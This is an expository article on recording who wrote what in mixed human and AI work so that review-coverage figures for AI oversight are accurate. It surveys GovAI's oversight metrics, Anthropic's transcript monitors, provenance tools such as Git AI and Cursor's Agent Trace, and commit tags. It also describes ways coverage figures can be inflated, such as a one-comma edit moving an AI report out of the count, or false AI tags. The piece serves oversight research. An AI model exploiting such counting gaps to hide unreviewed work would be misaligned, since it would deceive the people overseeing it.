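# Attributing authorship in mixed human and AI work for oversight statistics

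## Why oversight statistics need to know who wrote what

Review coverage is the share of AI-produced outputs that a person has reviewed. An output can be any finished piece of work, such as a change to a program, a report or an analysis of experimental data. If an AI system produced 400 outputs in a month and people reviewed 300 of them, review coverage is 75%. An organisation can publish the figure, or show it to an auditor, as evidence that people still check what its AI systems make.

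The figure matters more as the volume of AI work grows. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They argue that the volume of AI work alone could overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot follow.

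### The fraction and the three facts behind it

Computing review coverage requires knowing where each output's content came from, who changed it afterwards, and who examined the final version. The origin determines whether the output belongs in the total, and the examination determines whether it counts as reviewed. Changes made before that examination can affect both decisions.

Suppose a team finishes 200 outputs in a month and people approve 130 of them. A manager who doesn't know who wrote what can report only 130/200, or 65%, which combines checks on human work with checks on AI work. If origin records show that an AI system produced 120 of the outputs, and people approved 60 of those, coverage of AI work is 60/120, or 50%. The change history shows that an AI system revised 15 of the 60 after approval, so nobody examined the final version. Excluding those leaves 45/120, or 37.5%. On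 9 of the 45, the person who approved the output had also rewritten part of it. If the organisation counts only independent review (examination of the final version by a person who wrote none of it and can reject it), the figure is 36/120, or 30%.

The team did exactly the same work in all four cases.

Changes can also shrink the total. Suppose people rewrote 20 of the 120 outputs so heavily that the organisation now classes them as human work, which reduces the total to 100. Coverage rises to 36% if none of those 20 were among the 36 independently reviewed outputs, and falls to 16% if all of them were. The organisation can't tell whether its coverage figure is too high or too low without the records.

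### Software terms and a measured example

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from software, where teams already keep detailed records of changes. A commit is a saved change to one or more files, stored with the time and the name of whoever made it. A diff shows what a change added and removed. A pull request is a proposed change, often made up of several commits, for others on the project to approve. Merging a pull request adds the change to the shared version of the code.

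Commit records mostly don't show who wrote the code. The code-hosting site GitHub defines the commit author in its glossary as "the user who makes the commit", so a developer who asks an AI system for 500 lines of code and commits them under her own account is the commit author of all 500.

Bodkin and colleagues found that the rate of human review on GitHub differed between kinds of contributor. They gathered merged pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects, between 54,000 and 162,000 per quarter, and calculated the share that had received at least one formal review from a human other than the author. For pull requests from ordinary contributors with no detected AI use, the rate held at about 80%. For those with detected AI use, it was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, though the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. The rate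 was much lower for accounts that merged 300 or more pull requests in a quarter, which the paper calls fleet operators, and was below 30% at its lowest.

Relying on detected AI use weakens the comparison. By mid-2026 the researchers could trace AI use in 17% of pull requests, which they call a floor. AI-written code that left no trace went into the comparison group with the human-written code. If reviewers treat this hidden AI work as they treat the visible kind, the real gap is wider than the measured one. The fleet group doesn't solve this problem, because the researchers defined it by volume and not by evidence of AI use. The study measures well how often people review pull requests, but calculating review coverage of AI-produced work would require knowing the total amount of that work, which nobody does.

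### Four meanings of "author"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "author", which people use for at least four things. Review coverage depends on origin, which is the person or AI system that produced particular words or lines. Credit is about whose name appears on the work, and it follows the customs of a field. Legal authorship bears on who, if anyone, holds the copyright, and countries differ on how far work made with AI qualifies. Accountability is about who must answer for the work if something goes wrong.

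Inside an organisation, accountability is the meaning of authorship most easily confused with origin, because managers already assign it. In the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI performed. This rule is sensible for assigning responsibility but does not work for counting, because every output would have a human author. The number of AI-produced outputs, which is the denominator of review coverage, would be zero. The opposite mistake is to treat the accountable person's name as proof that someone reviewed the output, which would give 100% coverage even if nobody had read the outputs.

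A company can assign accountability for code after it is written, but it can't choose who wrote it. Someone has to record authorship when the work happens or try to estimate it later.

### The GovAI proposal

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives a detailed plan for collecting this kind of data. It sets out fourteen metrics for tracking the use of AI to do AI research and development, and its effects.

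Chan and colleagues define oversight as having two parts. An actor oversees a process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-generated outputs for errors. They call the amount of oversight that a process needs "oversight demand", and they separate this from the oversight that people actually achieve. The difference is the oversight gap:

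oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Oversight capacity is the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools that an organisation could use for oversight. Capacity doesn't guarantee that an organisation will achieve oversight, since a company may have the reviewers and still skip the review because of cost or negligence.

AI can widen or narrow the gap between the demand for oversight and the oversight achieved. Demand rises if AI systems make more errors than people do, if they generate more work that needs review, or if faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. It falls if the systems make fewer errors than people. Achieved oversight may increase when automation frees researchers to spend time on checking, although they could use that time to advance AI capabilities instead. It may decrease if companies employ fewer researchers, or if researchers lose the hands-on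 knowledge that lets them spot mistakes.

The paper examines changes in the demand for oversight but does not say how much is enough, because people weigh safety against cost and speed differently. Nobody can currently calculate the gap, then, by subtracting achieved oversight from demand. Review coverage measures one part of achieved oversight, the act of control, and gives little information about understanding. It can also stay flat while the gap widens. At 75% coverage, a team with 400 AI-produced outputs a month leaves 100 unreviewed. If output doubles and coverage stays the same, it leaves 200.

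The metric closest to review coverage is Metric #9, which the paper calls "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". A company would look back at a sample of its AI-generated outputs and record, for each one:

- whether it underwent human review, and of what kind
- how far AI systems assisted the human reviewer
- what defects it had, including bugs, security vulnerabilities and misconfigurations
- when people discovered the defects: during review, after review but before the output went into use, or after that
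- how severe the defects were

The sample could include randomly chosen pull requests, analyses of experimental data, and logs of how staff monitored a training run (the process in which a model learns from data). The company would report, by severity, the proportion of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find. The paper's summary of the metric also breaks the defect rate down by level of oversight. More frequent defects suggest a widening gap, and if the level of review has stayed the same, they suggest that demand has gone up.

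Metric #9 mainly produces a defect rate, but its first field also gives review coverage with little extra work, as the number of outputs with a human review divided by the sample size. Having both is better because coverage alone doesn't separate careful review from a glance, and a low defect rate might only mean that nobody looked hard. Chan and colleagues raise a version of the second concern, which is that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones.

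They rate the metric's feasibility as low to moderate and say it takes the most effort of the metrics they recommend to companies for tracking oversight. One obstacle is defining a defect, which is fairly clear for code but much less so for a scientific paper. The other is authorship, because in practice, they write, "outputs will be partly human-written and partly AI-generated", and organisations may need to build systems that track which portions came from AI. As an example, they point to a labelling standard proposed by Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor.

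The paper admits this as a practical difficulty, but it also affects the definition of the metric. Companies are told to record five things "for each AI-generated R&D output", so they must decide which outputs count as AI-generated before they fill in any field. None of the five fields records who wrote what. There is also no field for whether the reviewer contributed content, though a company could choose to note this under the kind of review. Two companies could follow the instructions faithfully, sort their mixed work differently, and publish figures that can't be compared. The paper accepts much of this, warning that companies may use different methods to attribute work to AI and that "human review" might mean a quick glance in one company and a detailed audit in another.

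Bodkin and colleagues also object that the GovAI metrics are lagging indicators and have no threshold at which automation becomes excessive. Chan and colleagues concede that many of the metrics lag. The objection about lag has less force against review coverage, because a company can calculate it on the day the work goes out, without waiting for defects to surface. The objection about thresholds still applies, since no obvious number marks adequate coverage.

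### What happens as most work becomes mixed

Some oversight figures avoid the authorship problem because it is clear who took the actions under review. For example, Anthropic runs automated monitors over the records of what its AI agents do. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that these monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. That is about 0.05% of the flagged transcripts. The authorship problem arises with mixed work, meaning outputs to which both a person and an AI system contributed content, whichever wrote the first version.

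How much the trouble matters depends on how common such work is. Suppose an organisation can either leave mixed outputs out of its review coverage or count them along with the purely AI-written ones. The difference between the two figures is

(mixed share of the combined total) × (coverage of mixed outputs − coverage of purely AI-written outputs)

Counting mixed human and AI work changes the reported review rate more as that work becomes a larger share of the total. Suppose people have reviewed 90% of the mixed outputs and 40% of the purely AI-written ones. If mixed work makes up a tenth of the combined total, counting it raises the reported rate from 40% to 45%. If it makes up seven tenths, counting it raises the rate to 75%.

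Mixed work seems to be the usual case at Anthropic, a large AI developer. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much of the company's research and development AI performs, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家 reported that, as of August 2026, none of the measured work was fully autonomous. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led about 26% of it, and more than 90% was at "AI collaborates" or higher, so roughly two thirds was at the collaborating level itself. Work at the "leads" level can also include human contributions, since the definition has a person supervising and correcting course.

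These percentages describe tasks and don't translate directly into counts of mixed outputs. They also rest on AI judgement, because Anthropic had Claude study how staff carried out about 15,000 tasks drawn from internal work records, messages and documents, and had a separate Claude grader assign the levels. They still give a useful rough picture of how the work is spread across the levels.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Over about the same period, the typical engineer came to merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human code review became a bottleneck. An organisation in that position has an obvious motive to count people's edits to AI drafts as reviews.

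According to a footnote, Anthropic's attribution system has gaps, and the 20% of code that it does not attribute to Claude includes auto-generated code that nobody wrote by hand. The 20% is therefore not a measure of what people wrote, and some of it has no reliable record of who produced it. If a company counts such lines as human-written, any AI-produced code among them is left out of the AI total, and if nobody reviewed that code, the reported review coverage goes up.

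## Classifying work by who drafted and who revised

For most outputs, who wrote the first version and who changed it afterwards determine whether the output belongs in the AI total. Combining these two facts gives six classes.

- Human only: people wrote every version, and no AI system added, replaced or deleted anything.
- AI only: an AI system wrote every version. People may have given it instructions, but none of them changed the result.
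- AI-drafted, human-edited: an AI system wrote the first version and a person then changed it.
- Human-drafted, AI-revised: a person wrote the first version and an AI system then changed it.
- Alternating: the work changed hands more than once, as when an AI system drafts, a person edits and the AI system revises again.
- Unknown: no reliable record shows who produced the content.

Deletions count as changes because removing one line from a program can matter as much as adding one.

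Classifying an output as human-only requires a complete record, since any gap could hide an AI contribution. One reliable record of an AI edit is enough to rule that class out.

### Why the direction of mixed work matters

A person who edits an AI draft has had the AI's text on screen. She may have read only the paragraph she changed, and her edit may not amount to a review, but she had a chance to notice a mistake. When an AI system revises a person's draft, the author knows what she originally wrote and may send the revised version on without rereading it, in which case no person has seen the final text.

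Light revision can still change meaning. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) compares reviews of scientific papers with AI-polished versions of them. One reviewer called a paper's analysis "interesting", and the AI changed this to "insightful", which is stronger praise.

Suppose a company has 80 mixed outputs in a month and assumes that a person saw the AI's text in all of them. If 30 are human-drafted and AI-revised, and their authors sent on 20 of those without rereading them, the assumption is wrong for a quarter of the mixed work, which a single "mixed" class would not show.

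Where a reviewer should look depends on who drafted and who revised. If an AI system revised a person's draft, comparing the two versions shows everything the AI changed. If a person revised an AI draft, the comparison shows only what the person changed, and the riskier passages are the ones the person left alone. For work that alternated between the two, the record should at least show who made the last change, because if it was the AI system, no person may have read the final text.

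### How existing schemes sort mixed work

Chan and colleagues give Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification for recording where code came from, as an example of a labelling standard. Tools that use it label ranges of lines with one of four contributor types (human, AI, mixed or unknown). Cursor defines mixed as "Human-edited AI output or AI-edited human code", so an auditor can tell from that label that a person and an AI system both worked on the lines, but not which one revised the other's work.

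Labelling by line limits the problem, because a tool can reserve "mixed" for the lines that both parties touched. The auditor could sometimes work out who drafted and who revised from timestamps and linked conversations. A company could also record this in the format's free-form metadata field, though other companies' tools wouldn't look for it there.

The open-source tool whogitit, which tracks code written with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, records when a person revises an AI draft but not when an AI system revises a person's draft. It saves each file before and after every AI edit, compares those copies with the version the programmer commits, and gives each line one of five labels. "AI" marks lines that the AI system wrote and nobody changed, "AIModified" marks AI lines that a person edited before the commit, "Human" marks lines that a person added after the AI's edits, "Original"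 marks lines that existed before the AI session, and "Unknown" marks the rest.

whogitit has no label for a line that a person drafted and an AI revised. In a test included with version 0.2.0, an AI system rewrites the third line of an existing file, and whogitit labels the line plain "AI". The same version attributes every new line in the file after an AI edit to the AI, so a line that a person types between two AI edits also gets the label "AI". These errors are fairly safe for review coverage because they overstate the AI total.

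The "Original" label can cause AI work to be counted as human, which is the unsafe direction for an error. When a file has no attribution data, the tool's line-by-line report marks every line "Original", and the code of version 1.0.0 groups whogitit's "Original" lines with human ones. Under these rules, a file that an AI system wrote before the team installed the tool would count as human work, although the tool has no record of its origin.

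For prose, the most detailed scheme comes from PAN, a workshop series on writing style and text forensics. In 2025 it ran a contest in which teams built systems to identify how people and AI had combined to write a text. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, set out its six classes:

- fully human-written
- human-written, then machine-polished
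- human-initiated, then machine-continued
- machine-written, then machine-humanized, meaning that AI also disguised the text's origin
- machine-written, then human-edited
- deeply mixed, with human and AI passages interwoven

PAN's scheme separates human drafts revised by AI from AI drafts revised by people, but it would need changes before it could be used for an oversight count. The organisers left purely AI-written texts out of this part of the contest, and the "humanized" class should be counted as AI only, because no person contributed to those texts. They designed the classes with ethical and intellectual accountability in mind. *LLM-DetectAIve* (2024), which supplied much of the training data, gives a similar reason for fine distinctions. AI polishing may be acceptable in an academic paper but unacceptable in a student's essay.

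Here is how the three schemes line up with the six classes.

| Class | Cursor's Agent Trace | whogitit, per line | Bevendorff and colleagues, PAN 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | Human | Human or Original | Fully human-written |
| AI only | AI | AI | Machine-humanized only |
| AI-drafted, human-edited | Mixed | AIModified | Machine-written, then human-edited |
| Human-drafted, AI-revised | Mixed | AI | Machine-polished or machine-continued |
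| Alternating | Mixed | AI or AIModified | Deeply mixed, roughly |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, sometimes Original | None |

"Deeply mixed" only roughly matches alternating work because it describes the layout of a finished text, while "alternating" describes how the text was written. A person and an AI system could take ten turns on a single paragraph and leave no visible boundaries between their contributions.

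Identifying PAN's classes from the text alone proved hard. Twenty-two teams submitted predictions for 140,756 texts, and the best system labelled 74.1% of them correctly. Its F1 score, which combines missed texts and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, averaged 65.1 across the classes, against 47.8 for the organisers' baseline. In the contest's other task, which only required systems to decide between human and AI, the same team's entry had an F1 score of 98.9, according to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025).

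The winning system did worst on AI-drafted, human-edited texts. It recognised only 61 of 2,557, or 2.4%, and no team got above 10%. It labelled 1,002 of the texts machine-polished, the class for human drafts edited by AI, and 425 fully human. An oversight count would leave those 425 out of the AI total. Scarce training examples explain part of the failure, since only 1,368 of the 288,918 training texts belonged to this class. Bevendorff and colleagues also found that human edits often obscure a text's machine origin. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reviews earlier work with a similar result. Across about 6,500 texts, expert editing made AI writing harder to detect, while AI editing did not make a text pass as human.

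Systems recognised deeply mixed text much more easily, and the winning system recognised 94.8% of it. But all 12,500 test examples came from one collection, in which a single AI model wrote the AI sentences, so the result may not carry over to other texts. Knowing that a text is deeply mixed also doesn't reveal who wrote which sentence. In a set of 1,445 essays and stories that people wrote with an AI assistant, almost half had single-author stretches averaging three sentences or fewer, which leaves a detector little text for identifying who wrote each stretch.

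Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) announced in *Overview of PAN 2026* that PAN's six-way contest would not return that year. In PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), teams only have to separate human from machine text. The 2025 scores are therefore the latest for this scheme, and newer systems might do better.

The more recent *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) sorts texts by degree of AI involvement into four classes: human, low AI, high AI and fully AI. For the two middle classes, the researchers had AI models rewrite human documents, lightly for one and freely for the other. Both classes therefore contain human drafts revised by AI, and the scheme has no natural place for an AI draft edited by a person. An oversight record needs both the amount of AI text and the order of work, since these are separate facts.

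### From labelled parts to one label

People usually approve or reject a whole output, so labels on lines and sentences have to become one label per output before anyone can count. There are four simple rules for doing this:

- Any AI contribution: the output is AI work if an AI system contributed any of it.
- Majority of content: the label goes to whoever contributed more than half.
- First drafter: the label goes to whoever wrote the first version.
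- Last to touch: the label goes to whoever made the most recent change.

Consider an engineer who asks an AI system for a note about a failed training run. The AI system writes:

> The run stopped at 02:10. The disk was full. Nobody lost any data. We restarted it at 09:00.

The engineer checks the logs, rewrites the second and third sentences and adds a fifth. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training.)

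> The run stopped at 02:10. A bad config file filled the disk with debug output. We lost two hours of checkpoints. We restarted it at 09:00. Priya will fix the config on Monday.

She then asks the AI system to tighten the note. It makes one change, cutting "two hours of checkpoints" to "two checkpoints", and she sends the note without rereading it.

| Rule | After the engineer's edit | After the AI's last change |
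|---|---|---|
| Any AI contribution | AI | AI |
| Majority of sentences, each credited to whoever last changed it | Human (3 of 5) | AI (3 of 5) |
| First drafter | AI | AI |
| Last to touch | Human | AI |

After the engineer's edit, two of the rules give one label and two give another. The AI's last change deletes two words, which changes two of the labels and makes the note false. Nobody has read the false sentence.

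The majority rule's answer also depends on the unit. By word count, the engineer wrote 23 of the 33 words in her version and 21 of the 31 in the final one, so the note stays human throughout. A five-line example in the documentation for whogitit has the same weakness: two lines are AI, one is AIModified, one is Human and one is Original. The tool reports this as 60% AI involvement, but if a company counted the AIModified line as human, the figure would be 40% and the majority label would switch from AI to human. Whatever the unit, the rule also hides small AI contributions in large human ones, which can matter because a single AI-written line can break a thousand-line program.

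The first-drafter rule is simple to apply, and later edits don't change the label. In the example, it gives a useful label only by luck. If the engineer had written the first version herself, the note would count as human work and the AI's false sentence would be left out of the AI total. The last-to-touch rule is easy to exploit, since a person can remove a 50-page AI report from the total by correcting one comma.

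Of the four rules, counting every output with any AI contribution is the best for deciding what enters the total. Editing can't remove an output from the total, and the rule needs only one reliable record of AI involvement. The objection is that it includes nearly everything once most work involves AI, and that it counts a report in which AI corrected one comma the same as a report AI wrote entirely. An organisation can answer much of this by publishing the count for each class alongside the total.

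### What the last-to-touch rule loses

Software teams constantly apply the last-to-touch rule, often without deciding to. Git-blame, the standard tool for finding out who wrote a line of code, reports the last commit that changed the line and that commit's author. To find a line's origin in Cursor's Agent Trace, a user also starts by looking up the revision that last touched it.

Meng, Miller and colleagues (2013), in *Mining Software Repositories for Accurate Authorship*, measured how often git-blame omits some of a line's authors. They built a tool that traces each line through every commit that changed it, and ran it on five open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the GCC compiler. Between 8% and 13% of lines had changed in more than one commit. Between 6% and 9% had more than one author, including about 1.07 million lines in Linux alone. For each of those lines, git-blame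 names only the last person to change it, even if that change was a single character.

Those projects predate AI coding assistants. The share is probably higher when a person corrects an AI draft or an AI system tidies a person's code, because the second party starts changing lines almost as soon as they are written. The study can't show how much higher, but it does show that the loss is common enough to matter even among human programmers. When AI is involved, the loss could also bias the count in one direction. If people routinely rename a variable throughout an AI's code before committing it, every line that contains the variable is counted as human work.

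Meng and colleagues instead divide the credit for each line by characters, so that one developer might hold 30% of a line, another 20% and a third 50%. They also found that a model using the fuller history predicted bugs better than an existing model did. However, their model worked line by line and the existing one worked on whole files, so the fuller history may not account for all of the improvement.

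Character shares would still miss the error in the engineer's note. The AI's last change only deleted words, so every remaining character in the sentence is hers and she gets all the credit. Labels on finished text also miss deletions. Cursor counts a deletion as a contribution, but Agent Trace attaches its labels to line numbers in the recorded version, where a deleted line has no number. An organisation that wants to catch such changes has to keep the sequence of edits as well as the labels.

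### Hard cases

**A person dictates every detail and the AI types it.** If the software writes down her exact words, the output is human only. More often the details are instructions, as when a programmer names the function, lists its inputs and describes each step, and the AI system writes the code. An oversight count should class this as AI only, because the AI system chose the lines and mistakes can enter between the instruction and the code. The programmer made all the important decisions and knows exactly what the code should do, so she is better able to check it than someone who typed a one-line request, but that isn't evidence that she checked it. whogitit stores the instructions alongside the lines they produced, so a reviewer can at least compare the two.

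**An AI system only reformats or translates.** Pure reformatting should leave the class unchanged. whogitit already partly works this way. If a formatting program splits one AI-written line into several, the pieces keep the "AI" label. But an AI system told to change only the layout is much more likely than an ordinary formatting program to change something else, so the exemption should depend on comparing the two versions, not on the request. Even a change in spacing can matter, because indentation in Python can change what a program does.

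When an AI system translates a person's draft, the safer class is human-drafted, AI-revised, because the system chooses every word of the new version and a dropped "not" can reverse a finding. Someone could fairly object that the ideas are still the author's, and that a company with offices in ten countries would fill its AI total with routine translations. Listing translations separately would deal with the volume, but there would still be a risk that nobody has checked the new text, particularly if the author can't read the language.

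If a person picks one of five AI drafts, the output is AI only, because choosing adds no words. The four rejected drafts don't belong in the total, because they never became finished work. The person exercised judgement in choosing, and if she read the drafts with care, the organisation can record the choice as evidence of review. Counting it as authorship too would count one act twice. If she instead assembles the final version from paragraphs of several drafts, she has changed the text, and the class becomes AI-drafted, human-edited.

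**Small edits gradually replace an AI draft.** Suppose an AI system writes a ten-line summary and a person rewrites a different line each day, so that after ten days none of the AI's lines survive. The first-drafter rule still classifies the summary as AI work, while the majority and last-to-touch rules classify it as human. The any-contribution rule classifies it as AI work if the rule covers the full history, and as human if it covers only the surviving text.

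*A Ship of Theseus* (2023) examines the related problem of who counts as the author of a text after an AI system has paraphrased it. The researchers' answer depends on the purpose. The original writer remains the author where ideas matter most, but the paraphrasing tool can count as the author where style matters most, as in AI detection.

When a person has rewritten an AI's draft, "AI-drafted, human-edited" is the better class for an oversight count, even if none of the AI's sentences are left, because the AI's decisions can remain after its wording is gone. If the AI's draft left the failed runs out of an analysis, for example, a person could reword every sentence and never notice the omission.

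If everything an AI system drafts counts as AI work, however much people revise it, then a manual that an AI system started would still count after dozens of people had rewritten it over several years, which is absurd. Classifying each finished output separately solves part of the problem. The original manual stays in the AI total with whatever review it received, and each later revision is a new output with its own class. That doesn't help when all the rewriting happens before the first release. In that case, the organisation has to decide whether any amount of editing is enough to move the output out of the AI total and, if so, how to measure the editing.

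## Recording origin with provenance tags

The most reliable way to sort work into the six classes is to record who made each change as it happens. This record, called a provenance tag, identifies who or what produced an output or part of one. Some tools tag individual lines of code, but most manual conventions put one tag on a whole change, document or image.

### Recording code line by line

Git AI is an open-source extension to Git, the system that most software teams use to store their code and its history. By design, it relies on coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run commands themselves) to report their own edits, and does not try to infer from the code whether an AI system wrote it.

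Git AI describes a recording process that starts with hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically before and after each agent action. When the agent edits a file or runs a command, Git AI makes a checkpoint by comparing the files with their state at the previous checkpoint. It attributes the differences to the agent and stores the agent's name and model. If a person changes the files between two agent runs, Git AI attributes those lines to the person.

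When someone commits the work, Git AI combines the checkpoints into one log and attaches it to the commit as a git note, which is text stored with a commit without changing it. The note lists the lines each agent session wrote. In the documentation's example, one session wrote lines 1–8 and 10–21 of a file, and another wrote line 9 and lines 22–30. The note also links to the full session, so a reviewer can look up the instructions behind a line.

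Each note belongs to one commit, and rewriting a project's history creates new commits. A rebase replays a developer's commits on top of a newer version of the project, and a squash merge combines several commits into one. Either operation would normally leave the notes on the old commits. Git AI copies the attributions for the final code after a rebase and merges them into one note after a squash, typically within a tenth of a second.

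Suppose an agent writes a ten-line function, a developer rewrites lines 4 and 7, and the agent then adds two more lines. Git AI should count ten AI lines and two human ones. The totals would be the same if the developer had written her two lines from scratch, but Git AI also counts the AI lines that people overrode in each session. An organisation needs that count to tell that AI drafted the function and a human edited it.

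### Working through Git AI's published example

The project's introductory file, Git AI's *git-ai*, includes sample output for 104 added lines, 28 by humans and 76 by AI. Of the 76 AI lines, 47 are counted as accepted, which Git AI's *CLI Reference* defines as "AI-generated lines committed without any human edits". By that definition, people edited the other 29.

| Who gets credit for the 29 edited lines | AI lines | Human lines | AI share |
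|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 76 | 28 | 73% |
| Human | 47 | 57 | 45% |

Under the majority rule, the same work is AI-written on one reading and human-written on the other.

However, the current version of Git AI could not produce this output. According to its reference page, the accepted count is "currently equal to" the count of AI additions, but the sample shows 47 accepted lines and 76 AI additions. The sample is probably left over from an earlier version. An older copy of the same file also lists 5 "mixed" additions, a field that the reference page no longer includes. The definitions suggest that the tool now follows the last-to-touch rule, moving an AI line to the human count as soon as a person edits it. If so, it would report the sample as 57 human lines and 47 AI lines.

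A newer sample in Git AI's *Commit Stats* has 93 added lines, of which 8 are human, 81 are AI and 4 are unknown. Unknown lines are not attributed to either an AI system or a known person. The older output had no field for them, so each one had to count as human or AI. In this sample, the AI share is 87% if people wrote all four unknown lines and 91% if AI wrote them.

A line counts as "accepted" when nobody changed it, even if nobody read it, so counting accepted lines as reviewed can overstate review coverage. A company that did this would get 62% coverage from the older sample (47/76) and 100% from the current version on every commit that contains AI code.

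Git AI's statistics also leave out some files by default, including lockfiles (lists of the exact software versions a project uses), generated files and third-party code copied into the project. This is reasonable for measuring a coding agent's productivity, but it means the AI total omits any changes an agent made to those files, and a bad change to a lockfile can bring unsafe software into a project.

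Git AI became part of OpenAI in 2026, and its home page now carries a banner saying so. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), summarising a report in the technology publication The New Stack, says that OpenAI hired the founders to join the team behind Codex, its coding agent. Their new job is to give business customers data on what agents produce for the money spent on them. A company that sells one coding agent now runs a tool that also measures competitors' agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. This isn't evidence of bias, and outsiders can check the counts because the code is open source and the notes sit in each team's own repository by default.

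### How a later edit hides an AI record

Cursor's Agent Trace, still at draft version 0.1.0, requires each trace record to have a version number, an identifier, a timestamp and a list of files. For each file, the record lists the AI conversations that contributed to it and the range of lines each conversation produced. The record can also name the model and link to the conversation.

To find out who wrote a particular line, Cursor specifies three steps:

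1. Use blame to find the revision that last touched the line.
2. Look up the trace record for that revision and file.
3. Find the range that contains the line.

Suppose an agent writes lines 42 to 67 of a file in revision A, and its tool saves a trace record for them. Later, a developer renames a variable on line 50 by hand and commits the change as revision B. Blame for line 50 now leads to revision B, which has no trace record because no AI tool was involved. The lookup fails at step 2 and never reaches the record for revision A, which still exists.

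A search could continue to the revision before B, as Meng and colleagues' tool did. The developer's editor could also save a trace that labels line 50 as mixed. The format allows both approaches but doesn't require them.

Cursor's content hash, a short code calculated from the text of a range, is a partial safeguard. Identical text always gives the same code, so a tool can recognise the 26 lines after someone moves them to another file. But changing any character in the range changes the code, so the edit on line 50 would also break the match for the 25 lines that nobody touched.

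Agent Trace leaves other choices to implementers. The revision field is optional, and the specification's example of a minimal valid record omits it, so step 2 has nothing to match for such records. Cursor also doesn't specify where to store the records or what to do after a rebase, for which it expects different tools to try different approaches. Two companies could therefore both comply with the format but recover quite different amounts of AI authorship from the same history.

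### One tag for a whole change

Many projects record origin more simply, with a line at the end of the commit message. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, has drafted guidance recommending "Generated-by:" followed by the tool's name. The draft isn't official policy, and individual projects may change the convention or ignore it.

The Apache Software Foundation's *Commit messages for AI-assisted code* gives four sample messages. Three are for commits that include AI-written code, but only two of those carry the Generated-by line. The third, for code that an AI drafted and a person edited heavily, begins "Reviewed and edited code generated with GitHub Copilot." A program that searches for the tag would miss this commit, and a count that treats untagged commits as human work would misclassify it.

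The phrase "reviewed and edited" also makes double counting easy. An organisation could take "edited" as evidence that the commit is mixed work and "reviewed" as evidence that someone checked it, when the person may have made a single pass through the code. Even if she read all of it carefully, she also wrote part of it, so her check isn't an independent review.

Searching for the word "reviewed" doesn't work either, because it describes a person checking an AI system's work in one sample message and an AI system checking a person's work in another. In the second message, a person wrote all the text and used an AI assistant to review the draft for clarity.

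Git's established tag for shared work is "Co-authored-by". The Apache Software Foundation's draft *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags* recommends it for another person who contributed meaningfully, for example by reviewing the work, providing the design or writing a section of the code. A person named in this tag could therefore be an independent reviewer or someone who wrote half the change. The draft also accepts the tag for AI tools, as a record of provenance with no legal claim that the AI is an author, and mentions a proposed alternative, "ai-assisted-by".

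Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*, a guide to software supply-chain records, objects to using the Co-authored-by tag for AI, partly because the tag asserts that a named person shares authorship. For an oversight count, the more serious objection is that software can add the tag wrongly. Version 1.117 of the code editor VS Code began adding AI co-author tags by default. Because of a bug, it credited GitHub's Copilot assistant with code completions that Copilot had not produced, even for developers who had turned AI features off. Microsoft reversed the default in the next version.

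False AI tags can raise reported coverage. Suppose people reviewed 60 of a team's 100 AI-written commits. A bug then adds AI tags to 50 human-written commits, of which people reviewed 40. Reported coverage rises from 60% to 100/150, or 67%. Bodkin and colleagues' GitHub figures suggest that false tags are more likely to raise coverage than lower it, because people typically reviewed ordinary pull requests more often than those with detected AI use.

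A dedicated tag would separate AI assistance from human co-authorship, which is why Attested Delivery recommends "Assisted-by". It would not have prevented that bug, since an editor can add any tag by mistake.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, uses the Assisted-by tag. Contributors should add it to any patch (a proposed change) made with AI help. This policy came in with Linux 7.0, according to *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026). Only a human may add the older Signed-off-by tag, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The person who adds it is also responsible for reviewing all the AI-generated code in the patch, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*.

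A sign-off shows who is accountable for a patch, but it is not evidence of review, because every patch needs one and the person who submits the code provides it.

Kernel developers have argued over how much the tag should record. The original format had fields for the agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. Brauner (2026), in the patch *coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the first two with "LLM" (large language model), arguing that naming products gave software companies free advertising and reviewers little information. In reply, Ryabitsev (2026) suggested adding how the contributor had used the model, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]".

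His version is the most useful of the three for review coverage. A patch from a contributor who used a model only for triage (sorting and assessing bug reports) contains no AI-written code, while a patch from one who used it for "codegen" does. The plain tag "LLM" puts both in the AI total. The model's name doesn't affect coverage, but an organisation would want it if it later discovered that one model made a particular kind of error.

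### Signed records

Anyone who can edit a commit message can add or remove a tag. Attested Delivery addresses this by copying the tags into a signed record when an automated system builds the finished software. The signature ties the record to a specific build at a specific commit, so nobody can alter it afterwards without detection.

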